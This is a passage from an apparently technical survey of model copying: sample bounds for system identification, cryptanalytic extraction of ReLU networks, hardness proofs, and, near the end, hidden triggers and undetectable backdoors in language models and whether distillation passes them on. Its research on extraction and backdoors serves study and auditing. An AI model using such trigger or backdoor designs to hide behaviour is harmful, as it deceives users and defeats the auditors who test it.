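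Dependence between samples also has a limited effect in some wider classes of model. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) finds that slow mixing does not hinder learning in linear systems whose next state depends on several earlier ones. In *Rate-Optimal Non-Asymptotics for the Quadratic Prediction Error Method*, Stamouli, Ziemann and Pappas (2024) study models that depend nonlinearly on their parameters. They bound the mean squared prediction error by a constant times the number of parameters times the noise variance, divided by N, plus terms that vanish faster. This bound matches the classical rate, and dependence affects only the burn-in time. The result requires that the engineer know the form of the model and that its parameters be identifiable from the data.

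Instability stops being an advantage when the engineer sees only outputs and the system has process noise. Zheng and Li studied repeated recordings that each start from rest, much as separate API queries do. Their method works for stable and unstable systems, and its error falls as one over the square root of the number of recordings. In an unstable system, however, process noise is amplified before it reaches the output, and their bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of each recording. Without process noise, the bound doesn't depend on the spectral radius.

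### How few samples any method could need

The bounds so far are upper bounds, so a better method than least squares might need fewer samples. *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2019) shows how much improvement is still possible. It compares the true system with a slightly different one whose matrix is at least 2ε away. A method that is accurate to within ε on both must give different answers, so the recording has to contain enough evidence to tell them apart. The expected evidence grows with the number of samples and with how far the state moves.

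For a system that only noise drives, they prove that any method that also works on nearby systems needs an N large enough that

λ_min(Γ₀ + Γ₁ + … + Γ_(N−2)) ≥ (1/(2ε²)) log(1/(2.4δ))

where Γ_s is the Gramian with its sum stopped at Aˢ(Aˢ)ᵀ. With one state, a = 0.5 and a failure probability of 5%, this means at least 81 samples for an error of 0.1 and about 7,950 for an error of 0.01. No method can avoid the factor of 100 here. With a = 1, the minimums are only 16 and 147, because the state wanders further the longer the recording lasts.

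This bound applies to each system separately, but its right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of states, n. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that does, for systems in which A rotates the state and scales it by a factor ρ. If N(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …) is less than a constant times (n + log(1/δ))/ε², every method fails with probability at least δ for some rotation. Least squares matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when ρ is well below 1. When ρ is close to 1, a gap of about √(n + log(1/δ)) remains between the upper and lower bounds on the error, and Simchowitz and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is the loose one.

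### Linear systems that need exponentially many samples

If noise or inputs directly affect every state, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. Tsiamis and Pappas show that it can grow exponentially when noise and inputs reach some states only through other states.

Their example is a chain in which each state receives a fraction ρ of its own last value and a fraction ρ of its neighbour's. Noise enters at both ends of the chain, state 1 and state n. The noise from state n has to travel through all the states in between before it can reveal the link from state 2 to state 1. If ρ is 1/3, each link passes on at most half the amplitude, because ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1/2, so less than a thousandth is left after ten links. State 1 also receives its own noise at full strength, which hides the faint signal from state 2.

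The number of samples grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so halving the signal at every link quadruples the number for every added state. The same factor of four appears in Tsiamis and Pappas's theorem. For some choice of ε and δ, any method needs

N ≥ (4^(n−3) / (3ε²)) log(1/δ)

samples for at least one system in the class they consider. Ten extra states multiply this minimum by about a million.

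When the data is noisy, controllability no longer guarantees that a short recording can identify the system. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that if the links in a controllable system can be arbitrarily weak, no finite number of samples is enough for the whole class. They rule out such cases by requiring every system to stay a minimum distance from being uncontrollable, but the exponential bound still holds.

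An engineer can use stronger inputs to reduce the number of samples needed, but their power must then grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Adding inputs at more states along the chain is less demanding. The difficulty depends on the controllability index, the number of steps an input takes to reach the most distant state. Tsiamis and Pappas prove an upper bound on the number of samples that is exponential in this index, and polynomial in the number of states if the index stays small. In their simulations of a similar chain, the sample count still grew exponentially with one extra input halfway along, but polynomially with inputs at every second state.

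All these counts are the number of samples needed to recover A, which is harder than predicting the outputs. A copy with the wrong link from state 2 to state 1 still predicts state 1 almost perfectly as long as state 2 barely moves. The error matters only if something later makes state 2 move a lot. Needing exponentially many samples therefore makes it hard to recover A and to predict the system's behaviour in conditions that the recording hardly covered, but its ordinary behaviour may still be easy to copy.

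### When the model class is wrong

Every bound above assumes that the true system is among the candidate models. If it isn't, the estimate still converges as samples are added, but to the wrong system. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung splits the expected squared error into a variance, which falls as 1/N, and a squared bias, which depends on how well the best candidate can imitate the system. Reducing the bias requires changing the set of candidates.

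Which candidate counts as best depends on the inputs. Ljung (2001), in *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems*, derives the limit of the estimate with almost no assumptions about where the data came from. In the simplest case, the engineer fixes the noise model H in advance and the inputs are uncorrelated with the prediction errors. The estimate then converges to the θ that minimises

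∫ |P₀(ω) − P_θ(ω)|² × Φ_u(ω)/|H(ω)|² dω

P₀(ω) and P_θ(ω) are the responses of the system and the candidate to a sine wave of frequency ω, and Φ_u(ω) is the power of the inputs at that frequency. The fit is therefore close where the inputs had most power, and errors at frequencies with no input power do not affect which candidate is chosen.

The effect can be large. Suppose someone copying the one-state system with a = 0.5 wrongly assumes that it has no memory and fits y(t) = k·u(t), where k is a single number.

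| Inputs | Value of k after unlimited samples |
|---|---|
| Constant | 12 |
| Alternating between 1 and −1 | −4 |
| Equal power in both | 4 |
| Independent random values | 0 |

Alternating inputs, like the constant input in the last section, give a copy that is perfect on inputs of the same kind and badly wrong on others. The mixture gives a copy that is wrong on both constant and alternating inputs. A copier who allowed for one state of memory and used random inputs would recover the whole system.

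Standard checks may not reveal the problem. Ljung simulated a long, thin rotating body, whose spin responds nonlinearly to a twisting force unless the force lines up with one of the body's main axes. He tilted the force by 0.1 radians (about six degrees), collected 10,000 data points and fitted a third-order linear model. The model explained 99.97% of the variation in the output when it predicted each value using the real earlier outputs, but 0.13% when it ran on the inputs alone.

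The usual tests on the prediction errors did not reject the model, and its calculated uncertainty was small, but the procedure had treated the nonlinear behaviour as random noise. With a tilt of only 0.003 radians, the system was nearly linear, and the model explained 99.39% of the variation from the inputs alone.

For a nonlinear system, even P₀ in the formula changes with the inputs, because P₀ is only the best linear fit to the data those inputs produced. Ljung warns that a linear equivalent found with one input may be useless for describing the system's response to another.

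## Recovering small neural networks exactly

A network of ReLU units is nonlinear, but it consists of linear pieces. Each piece covers a region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, and a few noise-free queries within that region determine it. Someone who finds every piece can therefore reconstruct the whole function. Researchers have done this for small networks, with errors close to the limits of computer arithmetic.

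### One kink and four queries

The function f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) is a network with one input and one ReLU unit. It is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 2. Suppose someone copying it knows only that the function is two straight lines joined at a kink. Queries at −1, 0, 2 and 3 return 0, 0, 2 and 4. The first two points lie on the line y = 0, the last two lie on y = 2x − 2, and the lines meet at x = 1. No other position of the kink fits, so these four queries determine the function at every x.

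This works only because two queries fall on each side of the kink.

| Queries | Answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 2, 4 | Nothing |
| −2, −1, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | The kink could be anywhere from 0 to just below 3, with a steeper slope the later it comes |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | The kink could be anywhere outside the range from 2 to 5 |

In the last row, more queries between 2 and 5 wouldn't help. A copy that follows y = 2x − 2 matches the target exactly in that range, but returns −2 at x = 0, where the target returns 0.

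Constant inputs hide parts of a linear system in much the same way, but an engineer can avoid this by choosing a persistently exciting input in advance. For functions with a kink, no fixed list of inputs is guaranteed to reveal the kink, because it may lie beyond the largest input on the list.

### What outputs leave undetermined

Rescaling and reordering units are two of several changes that leave a network's outputs exactly as they were.

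| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | 2·max(0, x − 1) = max(0, 2x − 2) |
| Reordering the units in a layer | Swapping two units together with all their weights |
| Changing a unit that is never active | Making its negative bias more negative |
| Changing weights on inputs that never vary | The weight on a pixel that is black in every image |
| Adding units whose effects cancel | f(x) = 2·max(0, 1 − x) + 2·max(0, x + 5) − 2·max(0, −x − 5) − 12 |

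Reordering works for any type of unit. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling requires a unit whose output grows in proportion to its input, so it fails for the smooth sigmoid and tanh functions. The pixel example is a case of what *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls input-nullspace invariance, which means that weights can change freely in any direction that the input data never covers.

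The last example in the table has three units instead of one, but its only kink is still at x = 1. The other two units both switch at x = −5, where their kinks cancel because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) catalogues combinations of this kind.

Rescaling removes only one unknown per unit, so a network with m parameters and n ReLU units still has m − n numbers to recover (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*). For a network with 100,480 parameters and 128 units, that is 100,352.

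### When the function determines the network

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, the function determines the weights apart from the order of the hidden units and sign changes. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit doesn't change the function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). His theorem applies to networks with no redundant units, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved a similar result for networks of any depth, under technical conditions that almost all choices of weights satisfy. For such networks, the function also determines the number of layers and units.

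The weights of a ReLU network are harder to determine from its function. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) show that a network with randomly chosen weights has a nonzero chance of having symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For any architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert construct a ReLU network whose function determines its weights apart from reordering and rescaling. But a copier can't assume that the target is one of these networks.

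Rolnick and Körding give conditions under which a copier can recover the architecture and the hidden layers' weights, apart from reordering and rescaling:

- Whenever a unit switches on or off, the linear formula for the output changes.
- For any two connected units, the surfaces on which they switch intersect somewhere in the input space.
- The weights don't belong to a vanishingly small set of exceptions.

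A unit that never switches violates the second condition. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives another set of sufficient conditions for the same conclusion.

These theorems assume that the copier already knows the function, or all the places where units switch, so they don't show how many queries it takes to learn either.

### How slope changes reveal weights

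In 1991 Eric Baum posed the problem of recovering a network's parameters, according to *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025). In 2020 Carlini and colleagues compared the problem to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. Their method is called differential because it compares the outputs for inputs that differ slightly.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

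f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 3) + 5·max(0, x₂ + 4)

The copier searches along a line through the input space and finds a kink at the point (1, 0). Queries close to that point give the slope of the output on each side:

| Direction | Slope before the kink | Slope after the kink | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂ | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The unit with weight 5 is active on both sides, so it adds the same amount to both slopes, and subtracting them leaves only the effect of the unit that switched. The changes of 6 and 2 are that unit's incoming weights, 3 and 1, multiplied by its outgoing weight of 2. Their ratio gives the incoming weights up to rescaling. The unit's input is zero at the kink, so with weights 3 and 1, the bias b satisfies 3·1 + 1·0 + b = 0, which gives b = −3.

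Carlini and colleagues find kinks quickly using the same idea as in the four-query example. They measure the line at each end of an interval and calculate where the two lines should meet. If the target's output there differs from the prediction, the interval contains more than one kink, and they divide it further.

The slope changes don't reveal which side of the kink a unit is active on. The function 2·max(0, 3 − 3x₁ − x₂) is active on the opposite side, but its slopes also change by 6 and 2. The copier still needs to find a plus or minus sign for each unit.

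In a network whose layers shrink enough from input to output, the copier can change the value of one unit at a time. If the output stays the same, the unit is on its inactive side. For wider layers, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs, or 2^d for a layer of d units. The copier can test these combinations offline, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of units, but the computing time doubles with each added unit.

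### Peeling off the layers

Once the copier knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the second layer as a new first layer. But a search for kinks finds kinks from every layer at once, so the copier has to sort them by layer. The inputs at which a first-layer unit switches on or off form a flat surface, so measurements at different points on it give the same weight ratios. Rolnick and Körding prove that a deeper unit's surface bends wherever it crosses the surface of a unit in an earlier layer, so measurements of a deeper unit disagree if the copier treats it as a first-layer unit.

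The copier also has less control over the deeper layers. For a typical input, about half the units in the preceding layer output zero, so that input gives no information about their outgoing weights. The copier therefore has to find several kinks of the same unit and combine the partial results.

Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues report that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to make the third unrecoverable. They therefore refine each layer before extracting the next, using the partial copy to predict where a unit should switch, querying the target to find where it actually switches, and solving for the weights again.

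### Results from 2020 and 2023

Carlini and colleagues recovered six networks this way. In the table, 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and one output.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Upper bound on the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 334 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
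| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Recovering the largest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, took less than an hour. The error bounds hold for every input in the test region, so the copies are accurate throughout it.

Earlier attacks were far less precise. Jagielski and colleagues' method used only 1.2 million queries on the largest network, but its error could reach 34. Rolnick and Körding's method needed 4.2 million queries for the 210-parameter network and failed in all ten attempts on the 420-parameter network.

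The search over signs had limited every layer beyond the first to at most 20 units. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) removed that obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Their method starts at a kink and changes the input slightly in the direction that affects one unit most, then does the same in the opposite direction. The change towards the unit's active side passes through the unit and usually moves the output more. A single test can mislead, so they repeat it at about 200 points for each unit.

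They tried this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units each and about 1.2 million weights. Trying every combination of signs would have meant testing 2²⁵⁶ possibilities per layer. Their method found the signs of all 2,048 units in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

However, the experiment took the weights as already known apart from the signs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*, so it did not recover the whole network from queries. In practice, the existing method for finding those weights failed beyond the third layer.

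### Deeper networks and lower precision

Liu and colleagues identified two reasons for that failure. In deeper layers, the measurements often don't provide enough independent equations to determine a unit's weights, so the calculation returns wrong ones. To address this, the team collected more measurements. Kinks from even deeper layers can also be mistaken for kinks from the layer under attack, so the team filtered them out.

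With these changes, they used only queries to recover almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of just eight units each. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space, a much weaker guarantee than the uniform accuracy achieved for shallow networks in 2020.

The type of unit also affects how deep an attack can reach. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero, so some information always gets through. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tested both types in their largest artificial network and recovered 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU, but none with ordinary ReLU. In these tests they had access to the target's gradients, hidden values and parameters, which an API user wouldn't have.

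Most of this work assumes that the target calculates with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. A 16-bit number has about three, so two nearby queries may return the same output even though the true values differ. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of rounding by using all of a classifier's scores at once. When one unit switches, it changes the slopes of all the scores in the same ratios, so each score gives another measurement of the same weights without extra queries. In tests with 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic, the improvement was clearest at 32 bits.

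### When the API returns only a label

Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a provider could stop their attack by returning only the most likely label. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used only labels to copy networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core.

The label from a two-class classifier shows only whether the output is above zero, which is one bit of information. Multiplying the output by a positive constant never changes a label, so the copier can recover the function only up to such a constant. To learn more from labels, the copier looks for the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The copier can locate a point on this boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels, and each query doubles the precision.

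*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, with bends where a unit switches on or off. With two inputs, the boundary is a line with corners. Two corners from the same first-layer unit determine the straight line on which that unit switches, which gives the ratio of its weights. The copier then removes that layer and continues with the next one.

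Chen and colleagues calculate that their method needs a number of queries proportional to 2ⁿ for a network with n hidden units, and that its computing time grows even faster. The method can therefore handle many parameters only if most of them connect a large input to a few units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced the method based on bends and argued that its query count and computing time grow only polynomially.

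### Units that never switch

The polynomial count depends on the assumption that the copier can make every unit switch without too many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025) that this assumption can fail in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units in each hidden layer to classify images of digits or clothing, then fed them random inputs. In each layer, they looked for units that were almost always active or inactive. For the most extreme units, the probability of the rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

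Someone copying a model with N queries will probably miss a unit that switches on for fewer than one in N inputs. If the share of inputs that switch a unit on fell tenfold with each layer, finding a unit ten layers deep could take ten billion queries.

A copier can ignore a unit that is always inactive, since it contributes nothing to the output. An always-active unit, which Ito and colleagues call a persistent neuron, contributes a linear function without ever producing a kink. For example, the function 2·max(0, x − 1) has its kink at x = 1, so a copier who can only query between 2 and 5 sees a straight line. If the copier leaves the unit out, the calculation for the next layer starts from incomplete values.

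Ito and colleagues measured the damage by leaving one persistent neuron out of the ninth layer and trying to recover the tenth. Extra measurements reduced the error at first, but then it levelled off. They argue that attacks on raw outputs face the same problem.

It is less clear how common such units are in practice. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-active units in their eight-layer networks just after random initialisation, but none after training. Depth may explain the difference from Ito and colleagues' results. Ito and colleagues also trained with a very low learning rate, which may have left the weights close to their random starting values.

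The proposed remedy, cross-layer extraction, doesn't require persistent neurons to switch. Because these neurons behave linearly, the copier can recover their combined effect from the kinks of the next layer and treat them as linear units in the copy. This worked almost perfectly in tests on networks with 1, 2 or 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer.

The resulting copy matches the target as long as those units stay in their usual state. If there are 13 of them and each changes state on at most one random input in a billion, the copy is wrong on at most 13 inputs in a billion. Its average fidelity is nearly perfect, but it isn't functionally equivalent to the target, and the two may give very different answers on an input that changes the state of one of these units.

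Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the one they criticise entirely theoretical, because the analysis assumes that the copier can locate every bend without numerical error. A later paper on label-only attacks, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), combines the search for bends with cross-layer extraction for units whose weights the copier can't fully recover directly.

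### How far this is from a language model

Nearly all these attacks rely on the same assumptions, and a language model behind an API violates most of them.

| What the attacks assume | What a copier of a language model faces |
|---|---|
| The copier knows the number of layers and units | Providers of closed models rarely publish the architecture |
| Inputs can be any real numbers, and the copier can change them by tiny amounts | Inputs are text, made from a fixed list of tokens |
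| The API returns raw outputs, or the exact label for every input | The API returns sampled text, sometimes with a limited number of log-probabilities |
| The target calculates with 64-bit numbers | Most models run at 16 bits or fewer |
| All layers are fully connected and use ReLU or similar units | Models use attention layers and, in most cases, smooth activation functions |

The requirement for tiny changes is especially hard to get around because tokens can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Smooth functions have no kinks, and Carlini and colleagues considered the need for piecewise linear units the only fundamental assumption of their attack.

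Martinelli and colleagues train copies instead of searching for kinks, so their method works for smooth functions and doesn't require the copier to know the width of the layers. They train several networks, each wider than the target, to imitate its outputs, and look for units that appear in all of them. These units probably correspond to real units in the target, because redundant ones differ from copy to copy. The method recovered small networks with less than 10% more units per layer than the target, but they note that no method of this kind has worked on a large scale.

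*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the existing polynomial-time attacks don't apply even to the image networks it studies, which are much smaller than language models, because those networks use 16-bit arithmetic and have layers that widen.

The largest network in Carlini and colleagues' 2020 experiments had about 100,000 parameters, and the 2023 experiment that recovered only signs used a network with 1.2 million. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, ten million times as many as the 2020 network. Even if 30 queries per parameter were still enough at that size, copying it would take 30 trillion queries. Recovering a single layer is more realistic, and for some language models an attacker can recover the last layer from the log-probabilities.

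## Why matching on every input can be out of reach

The attacks on small networks work because the copier can find the inputs where units switch on or off. But a network can behave unusually in one tiny region of inputs, with no sign of it in its outputs elsewhere. A copier who never queries that region builds a copy that is wrong there. For some quite small networks, guaranteeing a close match on every input would take more queries than there are atoms in the universe.

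### A bump between the samples

Three ReLU units are enough to make a function that is zero except in a narrow interval:

f(x) = 100·max(0, x − 0.44) − 200·max(0, x − 0.45) + 100·max(0, x − 0.46)

Suppose the target model's output is 0 everywhere except for a narrow bump, which rises from 0 at x = 0.44 to 1 at x = 0.45 and returns to 0 at x = 0.46. A copier who queries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets eleven zeros, just as if the target were zero everywhere. Choosing each query after seeing the previous answer doesn't help, because an answer of zero doesn't indicate where the bump is.

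If a model has one input and its weights are limited, a finer grid of queries soon rules out high bumps between the samples, because a narrow bump needs large weights to reach a given height. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 takes 11 queries for one input, 121 for two and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 15.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, turn this into a lower bound. Suppose the target could be any ReLU network with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers (at least three) of up to 3d units, and weights and biases between −c and c. Any method that guarantees an error of at most ε on every input, whichever of these networks is the target, needs at least

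m ≥ (c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / (1536·d·ε))^d

queries. Their proof places possible bumps on a grid so fine that any m queries miss at least half of them. A target with one of the missed bumps gives the same answers as a network that is zero everywhere, and no copy can be close to both. The bound therefore also covers copiers who choose queries adaptively or at random, and it holds however much computing power they have.

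For 15 inputs, seven layers, c = 2 and an error of 1/1024, the expression in brackets is about 4.7 × 10¹⁰, and raising it to the 15th power gives about 10¹⁶⁰ queries. A network of this shape has only about 11,000 parameters, a ninth as many as the largest network that Carlini and colleagues recovered with three million queries. The two results are compatible because their attack only has to work on networks whose units switch where the copier can find them, not on every network of a given shape.

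The tolerance in this example is very strict, since some networks in the class have outputs in the tens of millions. Raising the allowed error from 1/1024 to 46,000, about a thousandth of that scale, still requires at least about 10⁴⁵ queries.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Their method queries a fine grid and gives every other input the answer from a nearby grid point. No method does fundamentally better on the worst networks in the class. Other kinds of function are much easier to copy. For example, values at m distinct points determine a polynomial in one variable of degree below m, because the difference between two such polynomials can't be zero at m points unless it is zero everywhere.

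### Thirty units that hide a box

Jagielski and colleagues construct even simpler networks that are hard to copy. They give each of k inputs its own three-unit bump, which is zero outside an interval. A final unit adds up the k bumps, each scaled to a height of 1, and subtracts k − 1. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore responds only within a small box, where all k inputs are inside their intervals.

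If the box in an image model depends on ten pixels, each with 256 possible values, there are 256¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible boxes. Each query that returns zero rules out only one of them. At a million queries per second, checking them all would take about 38 billion years, and finding a randomly placed box would take half that time on average.

Searching for kinks also fails. The 30 first-layer units switch outside the box, but the final unit is inactive there, so their switching never affects the output.

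Even a copier who had the target's weights might be unable to confirm that a copy was exact. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Their proof uses a network whose output is nonzero only if some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a chosen total. Deciding whether that network differs from one that always outputs zero means finding out whether such a subset exists, and the number of subsets doubles with every number added to the list.

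### Why average accuracy takes fewer queries

A bump that is 0.02 wide in each of 15 inputs fills about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ of the input space. A copy that omits the bump still has almost perfect average fidelity, so a copier who wants only average accuracy can ignore it.

A counting argument gives a rough query budget for that goal. Suppose the roughly 11,000 parameters in the earlier example are 16-bit numbers, so there are at most 2¹⁷⁷⁸⁵⁶ possible networks. A network that differs from the target on at least 1% of inputs matches its answers to N random queries with probability at most 0.99ᴺ. After about 12.3 million queries, the probability that any such network has matched every answer is below 5%. So, with 95% confidence, any network of the right shape that reproduces all the answers agrees with the target on at least 99% of inputs from the same distribution.

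This budget grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not exponentially with the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues note that standard learning theory gives the same kind of result for average squared error. But these results don't give a practical way to find a network that fits all the answers, and that search can be the hardest part.

### Three kinds of hardness

| Kind of hardness | What stops the copier | What the proof assumes |
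|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic | Different targets fit all the answers | No limit on computing power |
| Statistical-query | Averages over the data carry almost no trace of the target | The method uses only averages of limited precision |
| Computational | The answers determine the target, but finding it takes too long | A particular cryptographic problem is hard |

The lower bounds based on bumps and boxes are information-theoretic. Statistical-query hardness applies to methods that use only averages over many answers, where each average has a small error. Training by gradient descent roughly fits this description, since each step averages over a batch of examples, though Berner and colleagues point out that not every version strictly does.

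Parity functions show how much this restriction matters. Suppose a light depends on a secret subset of 100 switches and is on whenever an odd number of them are on. A copier who flips one switch at a time finds the subset in 100 queries. A method that can only measure how often a guess is right over random settings finds that every wrong subset is right exactly half the time, so it can't tell which guesses are close, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to try.

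In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019), Das, Gollapudi and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with random weights whose units output only +1 or −1. Each random layer makes similar inputs less alike. If the cosine of the angle between two inputs is c, it is on average (2/π)·arcsin(c) after the next layer. In a very wide network, a cosine of 0.99 falls to 0.91 after one layer, 0.23 after five and 0.02 after ten. Two inputs that share 99.5% of their entries therefore produce outputs that agree on about 51% after ten layers, little more than chance. Any statistical-query method that beats guessing by a fixed margin needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth.

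Das and colleagues only conjectured this for ReLU units, and *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later extended the result to more general activation functions. Das and colleagues did test ReLU networks with 512 inputs, layers of 50 units and depths from 2 to 20. They trained copies with the right architecture on ten million random examples. The copies were nearly perfect for shallow targets but no better than chance for deep ones, and larger copies weren't noticeably better.

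The deepest of these targets had only about 73,000 weights. If those weights were 16-bit numbers, then by the counting argument ten million answers would be enough to determine the network to within 10% disagreement. The difficulty was probably in searching for the right weights rather than in a lack of data.

These results leave open whether a method outside the statistical-query family could succeed. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every ReLU network with two hidden layers from random examples, if a problem called Learning with Rounding is as hard as cryptographers believe. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under a related assumption, that networks with a single hidden layer are also hard to learn when the answers contain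 small random noise.

Another of their results matters more for model extraction, because a copier can choose its queries instead of relying on random examples. If either the decisional Diffie–Hellman or the Learning with Errors assumption holds, both of which are standard in cryptography, no efficient method can learn every ReLU network of a certain constant depth to a small average error, even with freely chosen queries and exact answers.

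The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which turn a secret key and an input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. A modest ReLU network can compute such a function. A copier who could predict the network's answers on new inputs could tell its outputs from random ones, which would break the cryptography. With a 128-bit key and one-bit outputs, a few hundred answers are normally enough to determine the key, but finding it could mean trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys.

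Networks with one hidden layer are easier to copy. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that learns any such network from chosen queries. Researchers don't yet know how many layers a network needs before copying it becomes hard.

### Hidden triggers in a language model

A language model can have a trigger, a piece of text that makes it behave differently. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt begins with a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. If a copier sends 16 million prompts of random tokens, the chance that any of them begins with the trigger is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The copier would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ prompts for an even chance of finding it.

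If the trigger works anywhere in the prompt, each random prompt of 1,000 tokens tests 998 positions, and the chance of finding the trigger rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Real prompts aren't random, so a copier using them would find a common phrase much sooner, but might never send a phrase made of three rare tokens.

The search becomes easy if a partly correct trigger visibly changes the output. If the first correct token changed the output slightly, and the second changed it again, the copier could find the tokens one at a time with at most 300,000 queries.

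A distilled copy can miss a target's hidden behaviour or inherit it, depending on whether the training inputs contain the words that trigger it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used a popular set of ordinary instructions to distil six language models that had existing kinds of trigger. The triggers produced harmful answers in 10% to 93% of attempts on the targets, but in less than 6% on the copies. The trigger tokens were rare or absent in the instructions, so training gave the copies almost no information about them. The researchers then built triggers from words that are common individually but rarely appear together. Each word slightly shifted the target's logits, and copies trained on those logits produced the hidden behaviour in up to about 60% of attempts.

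In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared copies trained on logits with copies trained on sampled text. Their targets refused to answer 98.5% to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Copies trained on 3,000 text outputs refused 0% to 5.5% of the time, no more on average than the same models before training. A copy trained on logits refused 85.5% of the time when the trigger was made of common words. Most of the results come from a single training run, but the gap is large and appears in both of the model families they tested.

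A model's owner can also design a trigger that is infeasible to find through queries. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature, which can be hidden in tiny changes to the input, and changes its answer if it finds one. They prove that if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even if it queries both as many times as its running time allows.

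So no efficient copier can guarantee functional equivalence for such a pair. The copier gets the same answers from both classifiers, so it builds the same copy, which can't match both on signed inputs. Someone who stole the altered classifier's weights would also get the hidden mechanism, even without knowing it was there.

### What testing can certify

A copier or an auditor can compare a finished copy with the target on fresh random inputs. If the two disagree on a fraction q of inputs, the probability that N independent tests all agree is (1 − q)ᴺ. With q = 0.1% and N = 2,995, this is just under 5%. So about 3,000 tests without a disagreement show, at 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%.

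| Disagreement rate to rule out | Tests needed, all in agreement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |
| One in 10¹⁵, as for the three-token trigger | About 3 × 10¹⁵ |

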